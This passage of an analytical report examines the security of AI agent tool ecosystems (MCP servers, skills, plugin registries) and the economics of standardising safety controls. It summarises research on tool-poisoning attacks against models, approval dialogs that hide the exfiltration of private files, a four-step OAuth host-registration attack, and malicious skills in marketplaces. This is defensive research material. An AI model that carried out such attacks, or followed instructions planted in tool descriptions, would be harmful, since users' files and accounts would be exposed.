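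A host that relies on its model to refuse attacks may lose that protection when the user switches to another model. MCP lets a host connect any model to any server, but it does not ensure that all models are equally cautious. Huang and colleagues also describe MCPTox, an earlier test of 20 models, in which attacks succeeded 72.8% of the time against the most vulnerable model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused most often, but still in fewer than 3% of cases.

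The test also shows how an approval step can fail. Claude Desktop and Cline displayed the details of each call before sending it, but long values ran past the edge of the dialog. A user had to scroll sideways to see that a request to add two numbers also contained the contents of a private file. A dialog like this would still count as an approval step in Majeed and colleagues' survey.

### Which tool servers require a login?

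Many servers don't use MCP's optional authorisation. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, found 7,973 live remote servers through search engines that index internet-connected systems. Of these, 40.55% offered their tools without any authentication, 30.45% used OAuth, and 29.00% used a fixed token or key. In a much larger count in November 2026, Pouryousef and colleagues found that about 38% of the addresses that either offered tools or required credentials were open. The two teams searched in different ways, so the small difference between their results is not evidence of a trend.

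Servers are sometimes left open on purpose, and most of the open ones that Zhou and colleagues inspected looked like tests or demonstrations. But one was an internal customer database that its owner had connected to the internet without a login. Anyone who found it could query more than 5,000 records, including names, phone numbers and home or business addresses.

Whether a server requires a login seems to depend largely on the company that runs its infrastructure. Sohail (2026), in *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem*, found that 53 of the 56 reachable servers on Smithery, a commercial hosting platform, required a login, compared with 10 of the 20 hosted elsewhere. Smithery puts its own login service in front of every server, so developers get this control without building it.

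This evidence is consistent with controls spreading through shared infrastructure, but it is limited. The sample is small and dates from June 2025, and developers who already cared about security may have been more likely to choose Smithery.

Logins also make another control harder to apply, scanning tool descriptions for hidden instructions, because researchers must be able to read the descriptions first. In Sohail's sample, 63 of the 76 reachable servers required credentials to do so.

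### How MCP spread a flawed way to register hosts

Before the authorisation server can ask a user to approve a host's access, it needs the host's name to show the user and a return address for the temporary sign-in code. Normally the host's developer registers these details with each service in advance. This does not work well for MCP, because users connect their hosts to servers that the developer has never heard of.

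In March 2025, MCP adopted OAuth and recommended that hosts register themselves through Dynamic Client Registration. The method was already an internet standard, but practically nobody had implemented it before MCP, according to the engineer Kenton Varda (quoted in Willison, 2025). Zhou and colleagues later found it on 1,118 of the 2,428 servers that used OAuth, so MCP is very likely the reason for most of this adoption. The evidence that MCP caused the spread is much stronger here than for approval steps.

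The flaw is that an attacker can register too:

1. The attacker registers a host under a familiar name, with a return address that the attacker controls.
2. The attacker persuades a user to open a sign-in link for that host.
3. The user signs in on the genuine page and approves the request.
4. The authorisation server sends the code to the attacker's address, and the attacker exchanges it for access to the user's account.

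A server can prevent this by restricting the return addresses it accepts. Zhou and colleagues found that 114 of the 119 servers they tested accepted any address from an anonymous caller. In total, 115 servers (96.6%) had either this registration flaw or a second one, accepting a host that never registered.

Zhou and colleagues tested a narrow group of servers, so their 96.6% figure may not hold for all MCP servers with authorisation. They tested only servers that supported the method, because automated testing was impractical on the rest. They started from 1,118 servers and removed duplicates, servers that failed to respond properly, and 316 behind strict company access controls, which may well have been better protected.

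Every one of the 119 servers had at least one flaw of some kind, and the commonest ones had something in common.

| Missing or weak check | Servers, out of 119 |
|---|---|
| Restricting the return address when a host registers | 114 |
| Requiring a one-time secret that ties the code to the host that requested it | 81 |
| Showing the user where the code will go | 72 |
| Comparing the return address with the registered one | 28 |
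| Refusing a code that someone has already used | 6 |

An honest host connects normally whether or not the server makes these checks, so the server's developer has no reason to notice that one is missing. This fits the idea that controls spread poorly when the other side cannot detect their absence. The check in the last row is an exception. All but six servers had it, even though an honest host uses each code only once and so would not detect that it was missing. A likely reason is that established OAuth software already includes this check, so developers get it without having to know that it matters.

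Not all of these weaknesses began with MCP. Zhou and colleagues cite an earlier study of 100 ordinary OAuth providers, which found that 97 left at least one known threat unaddressed. Attackers could get around the one-time secret at 43% of the providers that supported it, compared with 68% of the MCP servers. The samples differ, but the comparison suggests that many MCP servers would have had security flaws with any OAuth-based protocol.

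### The replacement and the fallback

*Enable URL-based Client Registration using OAuth Client ID Metadata Documents* (Carleton and Parecki, July 2025) proposed a replacement for the existing registration method. Each host is identified by a web address that leads to a list of its permitted return addresses, and the authorisation server rejects any other. This stops an attacker from combining a well-known host's identity with a return address on the attacker's own website. The November 2025 version of MCP made the new method the preferred one and kept the old one as a fallback.

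Zhou and colleagues published the 96.6% finding in May 2026, after the change, so it did not prompt it. The maintainers' stated reasons were largely practical. In *Evolving OAuth Client Registration in the Model Context Protocol*, Carleton (2025) separated the difficulty of running the old method from the risk of impersonation. Under the old method, every new installation of a host could add an entry to the authorisation server's database, so an administrator might see thousands of entries for one application. Carleton described impersonation as a risk under either method, which extra safeguards would have to address. The replacement may spread more easily because it saves work for the companies that have to adopt it.

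Under this method, an attacker can still publish a page for their own host and try to get a user to approve it. The authorisation server therefore has to restrict which web domains it trusts or make the unfamiliar domain obvious to the user. Desktop hosts are also at risk because they usually receive the code at an address on the user's own computer. A malicious program on that computer can give the genuine host's web address as its identity and wait for the code at the same local address. Carleton and Parecki acknowledge that their method is no better than the old one against this attack.

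The fallback to the old method also limits how much the new one protects servers. A host uses the new method where the server supports it and otherwise tries the old one. This keeps older products working, but a server that offers both and still accepts any return address through the old method is as exposed as before, because an attacker can choose that method. The server's operator can restrict the addresses or turn the old method off, but turning it off locks out hosts that have not updated.

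The fallback is not permanent. According to the Model Context Protocol release post of July 2026, a future version will remove the old method.

### How quickly do servers update?

A fix protects users only after operators install it. In *Remote MCP Endpoints After the Stateless Revision*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured how far the July 2026 version of MCP had spread. They contacted servers from the same 1,000 entries in the official registry on 24 October and 24 November, trying both the old and the new way of opening a connection. In November, they could determine which way 549 servers supported, and 400 of those (72.9%) responded only to the old one.

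Of the 523 servers that accepted the old kind of connection in November, 185 (35%) were much further behind. They selected a version from before November 2025, when MCP introduced the new registration method.

Change over the month was slow. Of 422 servers that supported only the old way in October and were still readable in November, 27 had added the new one. Sixteen of these were under a single web domain, so one operator's update may account for more than half of the additions. Another 62 servers that had supported only the old way became unreachable, some perhaps only temporarily.

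These figures measure protocol versions, not safety. The servers also answered without a login, so many of them probably have no need to register hosts. The study does show that a new rule in the specification, or a new control in an SDK, may take many months to reach most running servers. Hosts can also be slow to adopt changes. Wang and colleagues cite a count from August 2025, in which only 95 of 341 hosts supported MCP's newer way of connecting over the web.

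### How risky are published skills?

Skill marketplaces have often had no compulsory review. For *Agent Skills in the Wild*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 42,447 skills from two marketplaces in December 2025. They removed duplicates, very short skills, those not in English and those whose source had disappeared, which left 31,132. Their scanner flagged 8,126 of these, or 26.1%, as having at least one vulnerability.

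"Vulnerabilities" here include code that steals passwords, careless code that an attacker could exploit, and risky practices such as installing whatever version of another package is current. The scanner cannot reliably distinguish malice from negligence. The most common categories were ways of sending data to outsiders, found in 13.3% of skills, and ways of gaining more access than the skill's purpose requires, found in 11.8%.

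Liu and colleagues put 5.2% of skills, about 1,600, in a high-severity group because they contained patterns, such as disguised code and hidden instructions, that the researchers say strongly suggest malicious intent. However, the scanner assigned severity by pattern, and nobody judged the intent behind each skill. In a smaller sample that the researchers sorted by purpose, the scanner flagged 67.4% of the security-testing skills, which often have to contain code that would be alarming in other kinds of skill.

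The researchers also estimated the scanner's error rate by comparing its results with human labels for 200 skills. In that sample, 86.7% of its flags were correct, and it caught 82.5% of the vulnerable skills. If those rates held across the whole collection, about 1,100 of the 8,126 flags would be false alarms, and the scanner would have missed about 1,500 vulnerable skills.

The real number of false alarms could be higher, because a larger share of flags will be wrong if vulnerable skills are rarer in the marketplace than in the test sample. If half of the test sample had been vulnerable, and a scanner with the same test results flagged 26.1% of marketplace skills, only about 61% of its flags would be correct and about 19% of marketplace skills would be vulnerable. Even a correct flag means only that the skill meets the broad definition, and many such skills may never harm anyone.

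Other choices push the estimate down. Liu and colleagues excluded 7,353 skills whose source had disappeared, and marketplaces or users may have removed some of these because they were malicious.

Huang and colleagues report that an earlier scan of 1,899 open-source MCP servers by Hasan and colleagues found general security flaws in 7.2% and signs of tool poisoning in 5.5%. The 7.2% rate is lower than the 26.1% found for skills, but the two are hard to compare because the scans used different tools and definitions.

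The skill scan took place two months after Anthropic introduced skills, in the same month that Anthropic published the format for other companies to use. It therefore describes skills before most of that sharing could have had an effect, so it would be most useful as a baseline. Running the same scanner on today's marketplaces would show whether skills had become more or less risky as more hosts adopted the format, although other changes over the same period could also explain a difference.

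Meanwhile, sharing means a bad skill can run in more places. Its author does not need to know which hosts have weak controls, because the same folder works in all of them.

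## Why do rivals agree on a standard, and why might they leave safety out?

A shared format makes a company's product more useful, but it does the same for its rivals' products. Katz and Shapiro (1985), in *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility*, worked out which companies gain on balance. In their model, a buyer's willingness to pay is a basic value, which differs from buyer to buyer, plus an extra value, v(y), which grows with the size y of the product's network. That network contains only the firm's own customers unless the two firms' products are compatible, in which case it includes both firms' customers.

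A firm can charge the price p = A + v(y) − z, where A is the highest basic value of any buyer, v(y) is the value buyers place on a network they expect to reach size y, and z is the industry's total sales. Buyers have to guess each network's size before they buy, so if they all expect one firm to dominate, they will pay more for its product, and it may dominate for that reason alone.

For example, suppose A is 10, production costs nothing and buyers expect everyone to choose firm 1. Firm 1 sells 12 units, and a network of 12 adds 14 to each buyer's value. The price is 10 + 14 − 12 = 12, so firm 1 earns 144 while firm 2 sells nothing. If the products become compatible, total sales rise to 17 and the larger network adds 15.5 to each buyer's value. The price falls to 10 + 15.5 − 17 = 8.5, and each firm sells 8.5 units and earns about 72. Buyers' total surplus doubles from 72 to about 145, but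 firm 1 loses half its profit, so it will oppose the change.

Katz and Shapiro also find, more generally, that firms with large networks or strong reputations tend to resist compatibility even when it would benefit society, while firms with small networks tend to favour it. Farrell and Klemperer (2006) survey later research and conclude that firms probably choose incompatibility too often.

A large firm may be able to block a joint standard, but it has less control over adapters. Firms agree on a joint standard only if every participant gains, or if the winners can pay the losers. One firm can build an adapter alone, so only that firm has to gain. In the 1960s, for example, Honeywell wrote a program that let its computers run software written for IBM's. Katz and Shapiro also count copying another network's specifications as building an adapter, and they note that strict patents can prevent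 this.

Their model fits Anthropic's side of MCP's history well because Claude had far fewer users than ChatGPT and so more to gain from a common format. OpenAI's decision to adopt MCP in March 2025 is harder to explain, since under the model the firm with more users should resist. But the network that matters here is made up of tools, and other hosts benefit ChatGPT users only by attracting more tool authors. OpenAI had closed its plugin catalogue a year earlier, so it had few tools to protect. Anthropic had also published MCP openly, so OpenAI could adopt it without anyone's agreement. This explanation is an inference from the order of events, not OpenAI's own account.

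### Three contests over a format

Besen and Farrell (1994), in *Choosing How to Compete*, distinguish a battle to establish a standard from ordinary competition within one. Firms may agree or disagree about which kind of competition they prefer, and this leads to three contests. The payoffs below are invented. Each cell lists firm A's payoff first, then firm B's.

In one contest, both firms prefer to fight:

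| | B uses A's format | B uses B's format |
|---|---|---|
| A uses A's format | 7, 2 | 4, 4 |
| A uses B's format | 1, 1 | 2, 7 |

Each firm does better with its own format whatever the other does, so both keep their own and each earns a profit of 4. Their combined profit would rise from 8 to 9 if one adopted the other's format, but neither wants to do so because the firm that switched would get only 2.

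In another, both firms want a common format but disagree about which one. Economists call this the "battle of the sexes":

| | B uses A's format | B uses B's format |
|---|---|---|
| A uses A's format | 6, 4 | 1, 1 |
| A uses B's format | 0, 0 | 4, 6 |

Once both firms use the same format, whichever format it is, neither gains by switching alone. But if each holds out for its own, they can end up with a payoff of only 1 each. *Forking, Fragmentation and Splintering* (2017) calls this kind of failure to coordinate "fragmentation".

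In the remaining contest, a small firm, B, wants to be compatible with a large one, A, which wants to stay apart. The name for this is "pesky little brother":

| | B uses format X | B uses format Y |
|---|---|---|
| A uses format X | 5, 4 | 8, 1 |
| A uses format Y | 8, 1 | 5, 4 |

No outcome is stable, because whenever B copies A's format, A gains by changing it, and B then has a reason to copy the new one. The result depends on whether A can change its format faster than B can copy it, or can use patents to stop B.

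The battle of the sexes, with one firm moving first, best fits how MCP was adopted. By March 2025, Anthropic had committed to its format and other developers had written servers for it, so OpenAI was choosing within the top row of that table, between a payoff of 4 for joining and 1 for staying apart. Anthropic's transfer of MCP to a foundation in December 2025 may have reduced the disadvantage of using a rival's format, but OpenAI had adopted it well before then.

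Plugin packages are a less certain case. Before August 2026, every host had its own manifest, which looks like the 1, 1 outcome. Anthropic was not among the companies that published the shared package format. A firm with the largest plugin catalogue might stay out to keep its advantage, as in the "pesky little brother" game, but so might a firm that preferred a different design.

None of these benefits depends on whether a host requires the user's approval before deleting a file. Two companies can both benefit from a shared format, whatever controls they put around it.

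### How a required control can break an agreement

Adding a control to a standard raises the cost of joining. In Katz and Shapiro's model, when firms don't pay each other, a joint standard succeeds only if each firm's profit rises by more than its own cost of adoption. Suppose three host companies would gain 10, 6 and 3 from a common plugin format that costs almost nothing to adopt. All three would join. If the format also required a sandbox that cost each company 4 to build, the third would lose 1 by joining, so it would refuse.

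The three companies would still gain 7 in total with the sandbox, so the other two could pay the third to stay. But if they can't arrange a payment, they may drop the sandbox requirement so that the third company stays. How much this matters in practice also depends on how standards committees bargain.

This calculation leaves out the sandbox's benefits to users and everyone else. Katz and Shapiro show that, if compatibility has only fixed costs, any industry-wide standard that raises the industry's total profit is also good for society. But "society" in their model means buyers and sellers, not people whose records an agent leaks, so a format could pass their test and still do net harm.

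Security economics researchers Anderson and Moore argued in 2006 that "incentives are becoming as important as technical design in achieving dependability", a line Bucknall and colleagues quote. Incentives matter because the company that could prevent a loss often bears only part of it. Suppose a sandbox would cost a host company 3 per user and prevent an expected loss of 10, of which 2 would fall on the company, 5 on the user and 3 on other people. The company would save money by leaving the sandbox out. Zhou and colleagues found a real example in an exposed customer database, whose owner saved the work of setting up a login while the customers bore much of the risk.

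Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis object that economists have exaggerated problems of this kind, because owners and contracts can often resolve network effects. This is reasonable for some agent controls, since a bank that buys an AI assistant can require a sandbox in its contract and pay more for it. But the bank's customers do not negotiate that contract. Individual users rarely negotiate one for themselves, and they may not know whether the host has a sandbox. Grossklags (2008) observes that most people say they care about security but do not protect their own systems effectively, even when the technology is readily available.

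### How existing users slow a safer version

If a standard leaves out a control, adding it later means changing products that already work. *Installed Base and Compatibility* (Farrell and Saloner, 1986) studies markets in which users move gradually from an old standard to a new one. The first to move bear most of the temporary disadvantage of being incompatible with everyone else. This can produce "excess inertia", in which a better standard fails to replace a worse one.

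Suppose the old way of connecting to tool servers is worth 7 a year to each operator, and a safer one would be worth 10 once everyone used it. The first operator to switch can reach only a few hosts and earns 2 that year. If everyone else switches by the next year, the first operator has lost 5 and gains 3 a year afterwards, so it needs almost two more years to break even. An operator who waits avoids that loss. Uncertainty adds to the delay, because even operators who would gladly switch together cannot be sure that the others will follow.

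Farrell and Saloner also describe the opposite danger, "excess momentum". Once enough users have moved to a new standard, those still on the old one are stranded. The movers do not take that loss into account, so a fast switch is not always good. For example, a small firm with an old but well-protected server could lose its connections because larger firms preferred a new version for reasons unrelated to security.

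Letting products support both the old and new versions, as MCP's maintainers did with host registration, makes it easier to switch early but leaves the old weakness in place. Announcing a date for removing the old version gives each operator a reason to expect the others to switch.

Bucknall and colleagues describe a dispute over a security fix that was hard to adopt because so many servers already existed. In April 2026 the company OX Security disclosed that a host starts a local tool server by passing the launch command in its settings to the operating system without validating it. An attacker who can change those settings can therefore run any code. This behaviour is built into the official SDKs. One proposed fix would have restricted hosts to launching verified servers, but it would have broken the way every existing local server starts. Server authors would have had to publish new manifests,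 and host developers to enforce them.

Anthropic answered that MCP is designed to trust a host's settings, so the host's developer is responsible for safeguards. This is partly reasonable, since an attacker who can edit a program's settings may already have considerable access to the computer. But it means each host developer must solve a problem that could be solved once in the shared code. The dispute does not show that Anthropic refused in order to preserve compatibility, although changing the design will become harder as developers write more servers.

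Older internet protocols suggest how long such delays can last. According to Bucknall and colleagues, IPv6, the successor to the internet's main addressing system, became a standard in 1998 and still reaches only about half of internet users. Adopting it early was expensive because it is not compatible with the earlier version.

### Weakest link, best shot or total effort?

Several parties can often prevent the same failure, which gives each of them a reason to leave the work to someone else. How serious this is depends on how their efforts combine. Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, compares three cases, using the walls of a city as an illustration:

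- Total effort: safety depends on the sum of everyone's work, as when builders add to one wall.
- Weakest link: safety depends on the least work anyone does, as when attackers climb the wall at its lowest point.
- Best shot: safety depends on the most work anyone does, as when a city has several walls and only the highest matters.

Each party in the model chooses an effort x at a cost of c per unit. It values a working system at v, so its payoff is P(F)v − cx, where F is the combined effort and P(F) is the chance that the system works.

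Take a host company that values a working system at 10 and a tool author who values it at 2. Effort costs each of them 1 per unit, and the chance of success is 1 − e^(−F), so each extra unit of effort removes the same proportion of the remaining risk. The results are:

| Case | Who does the work | Chance of success | Best achievable for the two together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total effort | Host only | 90% | 92% |
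| Best shot | Host only | 90% | 92% |
| Weakest link | Both, at the author's level | 50% | 83% |

Under total effort or best shot, the author does nothing, but the host cares enough to do nearly all the worthwhile work. Under weakest link, extra work by the host would be wasted unless the author did more too. The large gap in this case arises because the author and host have different costs and benefits. If these were identical, Varian's model would have no shortfall under weakest link, provided the two coordinated on the best of several possible outcomes.

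Varian's cases can be applied to agent controls by asking whose failure would let the harm through:

| Control | Who has to act | Closest case |
|---|---|---|
| Approval step protecting a shared account | Every host that can reach the account | Weakest link |
| Permission limit on one tool | Host or server, since the stricter limit applies | Best shot |
| Sandbox protecting files that several hosts can reach | Every host that can reach the files | Weakest link |
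| Identity check | Host, server and authorisation server | Weakest link |
| Signature | Author signs and host checks | Weakest link |
| Capability declaration | Author declares and host enforces | Weakest link |
| Public scan for malicious tools | Any registry or researcher who shares the results | Best shot |
| Log | Each program records its part | Total effort |

Which case fits best can depend on where the system's boundaries are drawn. Sandboxing is a weakest-link case if a malicious script can reach the same files through another host. Within one host, the sandbox, the approval step and the model's own refusals are layers of defence. If they fail independently, the chance that all of them fail is the product of their separate chances of failing, which is total effort in the formula above. If they all miss the same attacks, only the strongest layer matters, so best shot is closer.

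When some parties can do the work more easily than others, adding parties makes a total-effort system more reliable, because the group is more likely to include someone who finds the work easy, but it makes a weakest-link system less reliable. MCP makes it easy to connect many servers in one session. If each server independently has a 5% chance of being careless, the chance that at least one is careless rises from 5% with one server to about 40% with ten.

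Varian also considers an attacker, who gives up if its ratio of cost to benefit is higher than the defender's. If the defender's cost is 1 and its benefit is 4, its ratio is 0.25. An attacker with a cost of 2 and a benefit of 5 has a ratio of 0.4 and gives up. But if a malicious skill works in four hosts instead of one, the attacker's benefit may rise to 20, which lowers its ratio to 0.1 and makes the attack worthwhile. A shared format can also lower the defender's ratio if one defence protects several hosts.

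The legal remedy also differs between the cases. Varian finds that under total effort, the party who can prevent the failure most cheaply should pay for the losses it causes others. Under weakest link, making one party pay regardless of fault is generally not enough, so a court should set a minimum level of care and hold liable anyone who falls below it. For most of the controls in the table, that minimum would apply to both authors and hosts.

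### When does signing a tool start to pay?

Even a party willing to do its share may gain nothing until others act. In *Bootstrapping the Adoption of Internet Security Protocols*, Ozment and Schechter (2006) model this as a threshold: a user adopts a security technology only when its benefit, which grows with the number of adopters, exceeds the user's cost. A group that would gain if everyone adopted the technology could therefore never start, because the first few adopters would lose.

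Another drawback of authentication is that recipients must decide how to treat unsigned messages. Suppose Bob receives an unsigned email that appears to come from Alice. If he accepts it, signatures have not protected him from forgeries. If he rejects all unsigned messages, he loses contact with honest people who do not sign. A host must likewise choose between accepting unsigned tools, which may be forged, and rejecting them all, including those from honest developers.

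An invented example shows how tool authors and hosts can each lack a reason to act until enough of the other group does. An author gains 5e from signing a tool and loses 1, where e is the share of users on hosts that refuse unsigned tools, so signing is worthwhile when e is above 0.2. A host gains 2 by refusing unsigned tools but loses 10(1 − s), where s is the share of tools that are signed, so refusing is worthwhile when s is above 0.8.

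At the start, nobody signs and no host refuses. An author who signed would lose 1, and a host that refused unsigned tools would lose 8, since it would have no tools left. If everyone changed together, each author would gain 4 and each host would gain 2. Whether they get there depends on the size of the hosts:

- A host with 25% of users can tip the market alone. If it refuses unsigned tools, an author gains 1.25 by signing and pays 1, so every author signs. Every other host can then refuse unsigned tools at no cost.
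- A host with 15% cannot. An author would gain only 0.75, so nobody signs and the host keeps losing 8.
- If a host with 85% of users accepts everything, the other hosts cannot tip the market even by acting together, because they have only 15% between them.

A host that can tip the market may still decide not to. The 25% host loses 8 in each period before the authors respond and gains 2 in each period after that. If the authors take one month to sign, the host needs four more months to recover the loss. Every other host gets the same benefit without that loss, so each has a reason to wait for another to go first.

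The result also depends heavily on the assumption that all authors have the same signing cost. Suppose instead that these costs are spread evenly between 0 and 5. If the host with 25% of users refuses unsigned tools, only a quarter of authors sign, and the host still loses 5.5. Hosts with more than 80% of users between them would have to refuse together before they gained from it. Abandoned tools could block the change entirely, because s cannot rise above 0.8 if more than a fifth of tools have no active author. However, a host might not mind losing tools that nobody uses.

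A shared signature format would make the threshold easier to reach. If two hosts with 15% each required different signatures, an author would spend 1 on each signature and gain 0.75 from it, losing 0.25 on each. With a shared format, one signature would work for both hosts, so the author would spend 1 and gain 1.5. MCP and Agent Skills have no shared signing rule, so authors cannot count on one signature satisfying several hosts.

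Reducing costs or starting with a smaller group can also get adoption past the threshold. If a free signing service cut the author's cost to 0.5, a host with 15% of users could tip the market. Ozment and Schechter also discuss mandates, either for everyone or for enough users to reach the threshold, and bundling security with something that benefits early adopters. Browser makers and card companies used some of these methods to spread HTTPS, the secure form of the web's protocol.

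Security can also spread inside an organisation first. SSH, a secure way to control another computer, spread quickly because a company could get most of the benefit by using it on its own machines, and because its commands worked much like the ones they replaced. Companies also used IPsec, which can encrypt any internet traffic, for private connections to their own networks, but that did little to spread it elsewhere. A company that required signatures on its internal tools might likewise have no effect on public tools.

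A host would also lose less if it knew which publishers always sign their tools. Ozment and Schechter suggest publishing this kind of information in signed records in the internet's address system. A tool registry could similarly list the publishers that always sign. The host could then refuse an unsigned tool that claimed to come from a listed publisher, while still accepting unsigned tools from everyone else. This would stop someone from impersonating a well-known company, but it wouldn't stop a new publisher from offering a malicious tool.

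Many hosts might prefer to warn users about unsigned tools instead of refusing them, but warnings work poorly when few authors sign their tools. Trammell (2018), in *Optional Security Is Not An Option*, gives the base-rate fallacy, the tendency to overlook how common something is, as one reason that optional security protocols have been hard to deploy. Suppose 10 of 1,000 tools are malicious and unsigned. If a fifth of the legitimate tools are signed, the host warns about 802 tools, and about 99% of those warnings concern legitimate ones. Users will soon learn to ignore them. If 99% of the legitimate tools are signed, the host warns about only 20 tools, and half of them are malicious.

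The example leaves out factors that could change the result. Malicious publishers can sign tools too, so the host's gain of 2 might be too high. Users may also leave a host that refuses their tools. If the 25% host lost more than a fifth of its users before tool authors responded, its share would fall below 20% and authors would no longer have a reason to sign.

Safety could also attract customers. If refusing unsigned tools brought a host an extra 9 from cautious businesses, the host would have a net gain of 1 even when nobody had signed. A host with 15% of users could then keep refusing as long as those customers stayed. If a second host of the same size also refused, signing would be worthwhile for every author.

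## How can a large platform control what surrounds an open standard?

A host with enough users can push a whole market towards signed tools, so it matters how hosts get their users. Some attract them with a better product, while a company that already has many users can add a host to something they use every day, such as an operating system, an office suite or a chatbot.

Economists call this *platform envelopment*. *Platform Envelopment* (Eisenmann, Parker and Van Alstyne, 2007 working paper; journal article 2011) describes it as a way to beat an established rival without a much better product. One case in the paper is RealNetworks, which invented streaming media software and had more than 90% of the market in 1998. It gave its player away and charged audio and video publishers for server software. Microsoft then added its own player to Windows and a streaming server to Windows NT Server,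 both at no extra charge. Microsoft's software offered no major improvement, but the two companies had largely the same users, and RealNetworks rapidly lost market share.

### How a bundle takes a rival's customers

Suppose 1,000 people might buy an operating system from one firm and a tool manager from another. Each person values each product at somewhere between $0 and $100, with every amount equally likely and no link between the two values. Copies cost nothing to make. Each firm earns the most by charging $50 and sells to 500 people.

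The operating system firm now writes an equally good tool manager. If it sold this separately, the rival could keep its customers by charging slightly less. Instead, the firm sells the two only as a $100 bundle.

| | Operating system firm's revenue | Rival's customers | Rival's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the bundle | $25,000 | 500 | $25,000 |
| Bundle, and the rival still charges $50 | $37,500 | 250 | $12,500 |
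| Bundle, and the rival cuts its price to $33 | $27,800 | 444 | $14,800 |

The rival loses half its customers if it keeps its price, because anyone who values the operating system at more than $50 would prefer the bundle. The rival can win many of them back by cutting its price, but it recovers little of the lost revenue. Network effects would make its position worse.

Eisenmann and colleagues find that the conditions for success depend on how the two platforms are related:

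- People use complements together, like Windows and a media player. Bundling them works best when most users of one also use the other.
- Weak substitutes serve the same broad purpose in different ways, like DVD rental shops and DVDs by post. Customers won't pay full price for both, so the firm needs large savings from running them together.
- Unrelated platforms, such as mobile phones and handheld game consoles, need many shared users as well as savings from shared parts.

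The older platform often survives envelopment. Of the 42 examples that Eisenmann and colleagues collected, the newcomer largely or fully displaced its target in four, entered successfully alongside it in 30, and failed or was doing poorly in eight. One failure was eBay's own payment service, even though eBay ran the auctions people were paying for. eBay later bought the rival service, PayPal. Eisenmann and colleagues chose the examples to develop their theory, so the counts don't show how often envelopment succeeds.

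### From an operating system to an approval screen

An operating system, a host and a tool registry are complements. A company could envelop the market for agent tools in five steps:

1. It adds a registry that uses MCP. Thousands of tool servers already work with the protocol, so the registry can offer useful tools quickly.
2. It adds a host, which users find already installed.
3. It connects both to the login system and management software that its business customers already use.
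4. It designs the approval screen and chooses the default, which many users never change.
5. Tool authors adapt to the registry's rules because most of their users are there. Independent registries attract fewer authors and become less useful.

The protocol stays open throughout, and a rival host can still connect to the same servers, but the company controls which servers most people see and what happens before a call. MCP may make envelopment easier, because the company doesn't have to persuade tool authors to support a new format. But authors can also list one server in several registries with little extra effort, which makes the fifth step less likely to drive out independent registries.

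Economists of the Chicago School doubted that a monopolist could gain by bundling complements, since customers will pay only so much for the whole package. According to Eisenmann and colleagues, Michael Whinston showed that this argument holds only if the complement's market is perfectly competitive, the complement has no economies of scale, and nobody has a use for it without the monopolist's product. Tool registries fail at least the last two conditions, because they become more useful as they grow and people also use tools on other systems. A platform may therefore profit from taking over the registry even though it cannot charge for the protocol.

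### What do the platforms require of tools?

Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic each run a catalogue of tools and publish rules for it. Microsoft describes a registry, still in preview, that is built into Windows. OpenAI's *Plugin guidelines* cover the directory that ChatGPT shares with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Anthropic has a policy for everything in its Claude directories.

| Control | MCP standard | Microsoft | OpenAI | Anthropic |
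|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool labels | Optional | Developers list their tools in advance | Three labels required | Title and read-only or destructive label required |
| Publisher identity | Unverified name | Package identity for isolated servers | Verified person or business | Verified contact details |
| Review | None | Packaging rules | Review before listing; automatic scan of skills | Automatic scan; closer testing for some |
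| Isolation of local servers | Not required | Separate Windows session and account | No rule in the guidelines | No rule in the policy |
| Default for tool calls | Confirmation recommended for sensitive operations | Windows asks before servers can read the user's files | Low-risk actions run without asking | Automated check in most Claude apps |

OpenAI and Anthropic are stricter about tool labels than the standard is. OpenAI requires developers to state whether each tool is read-only, whether it can be destructive and whether it reaches outside systems. Its automated review can flag labels that look wrong. In the forum post *Clarification needed on rejection feedback*, a developer quotes a rejection made on these grounds and because the developer's name did not match the verified one. According to Anthropic's *What is MCP?*, missing labels account for 30% of rejections from its directory,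 more than any other reason.

These rules can benefit people who use neither company's products. A server sends a tool's labels to every host as part of the tool's description, so a developer who adds them to get into ChatGPT's directory usually supplies them to other hosts too. Controls that belong to the platform, such as isolation on Windows, don't spread this way.

Anthropic also warns that developers can change their tools after it has checked them, so a review can go out of date. It automatically scans each submitted connector (its name for a connection to an outside tool server) and lists it as "Community" by default. Reviewers test every tool in the connectors it labels "Verified", but the company says this is not a security audit. Users can also add a custom connector that Anthropic has never reviewed.

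Anthropic's rules on publisher identity are looser than those of MCP's own public registry, which makes publishers prove that they control their web domain. Anthropic's directory policy requires developers to own or control the addresses their software connects to, but it doesn't require the same proof and relies more on the developer's word. Neither Anthropic's policy nor OpenAI's guidelines require a digital signature, so other hosts can't count on having one to check.

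### Isolation on Windows

Microsoft goes further than the standard in isolating servers. A packaged server runs under its own account, in a separate session from the user's, and cannot directly reach the user's files, passwords, settings or open windows. According to Microsoft's (2025) announcement of the system, all traffic between agents and servers in the registry passes through a Microsoft proxy. Each server also has its own audit trail.

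File permissions are the weak point because Windows grants them to the host, and every server the host uses shares them. Suppose a user has connected a photo organiser and a weather service to the same assistant, and gives the photo organiser access to the Pictures folder. Without knowing it, the user has also let the weather service read the photos, and because isolated servers can use the internet, the service could send them elsewhere.

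Some servers cannot run in isolation, including those packaged as MCP bundles, a portable format for local servers. Windows hides these servers from agents unless the user turns on "Reduce protections for agent connectors", a setting Microsoft intends for testing. This cautious default will protect people less well if many popular servers come only as bundles, since each one gives users a reason to change the setting.

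### Does replacing the approval step weaken the default?

ChatGPT automatically approves low-risk actions in connected apps unless the user or an administrator has chosen otherwise. OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* explains that higher-risk actions may need confirmation and that ChatGPT refuses some outright. Users can make ChatGPT ask every time. The standard account-wide setting doesn't let them allow all actions, but they may be able to do so for a single app.

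This largely follows MCP's recommendation to confirm sensitive operations, provided that OpenAI judges the risk correctly. It departs from the recommendation to show users what a call contains before sending it, because users can't review calls that run automatically. For example, a search is usually low-risk, but the search terms might include a patient's name.

OpenAI also uses a sandbox to isolate work on the user's own computer. By default, Codex and the ChatGPT desktop app can edit files and run routine commands in the current workspace, but they ask before going beyond it or using the internet (OpenAI's *权限*, or "Permissions"). A user can send those requests to an automatic reviewer without changing the sandbox's limits. Full access removes both the sandbox and the approval requests.

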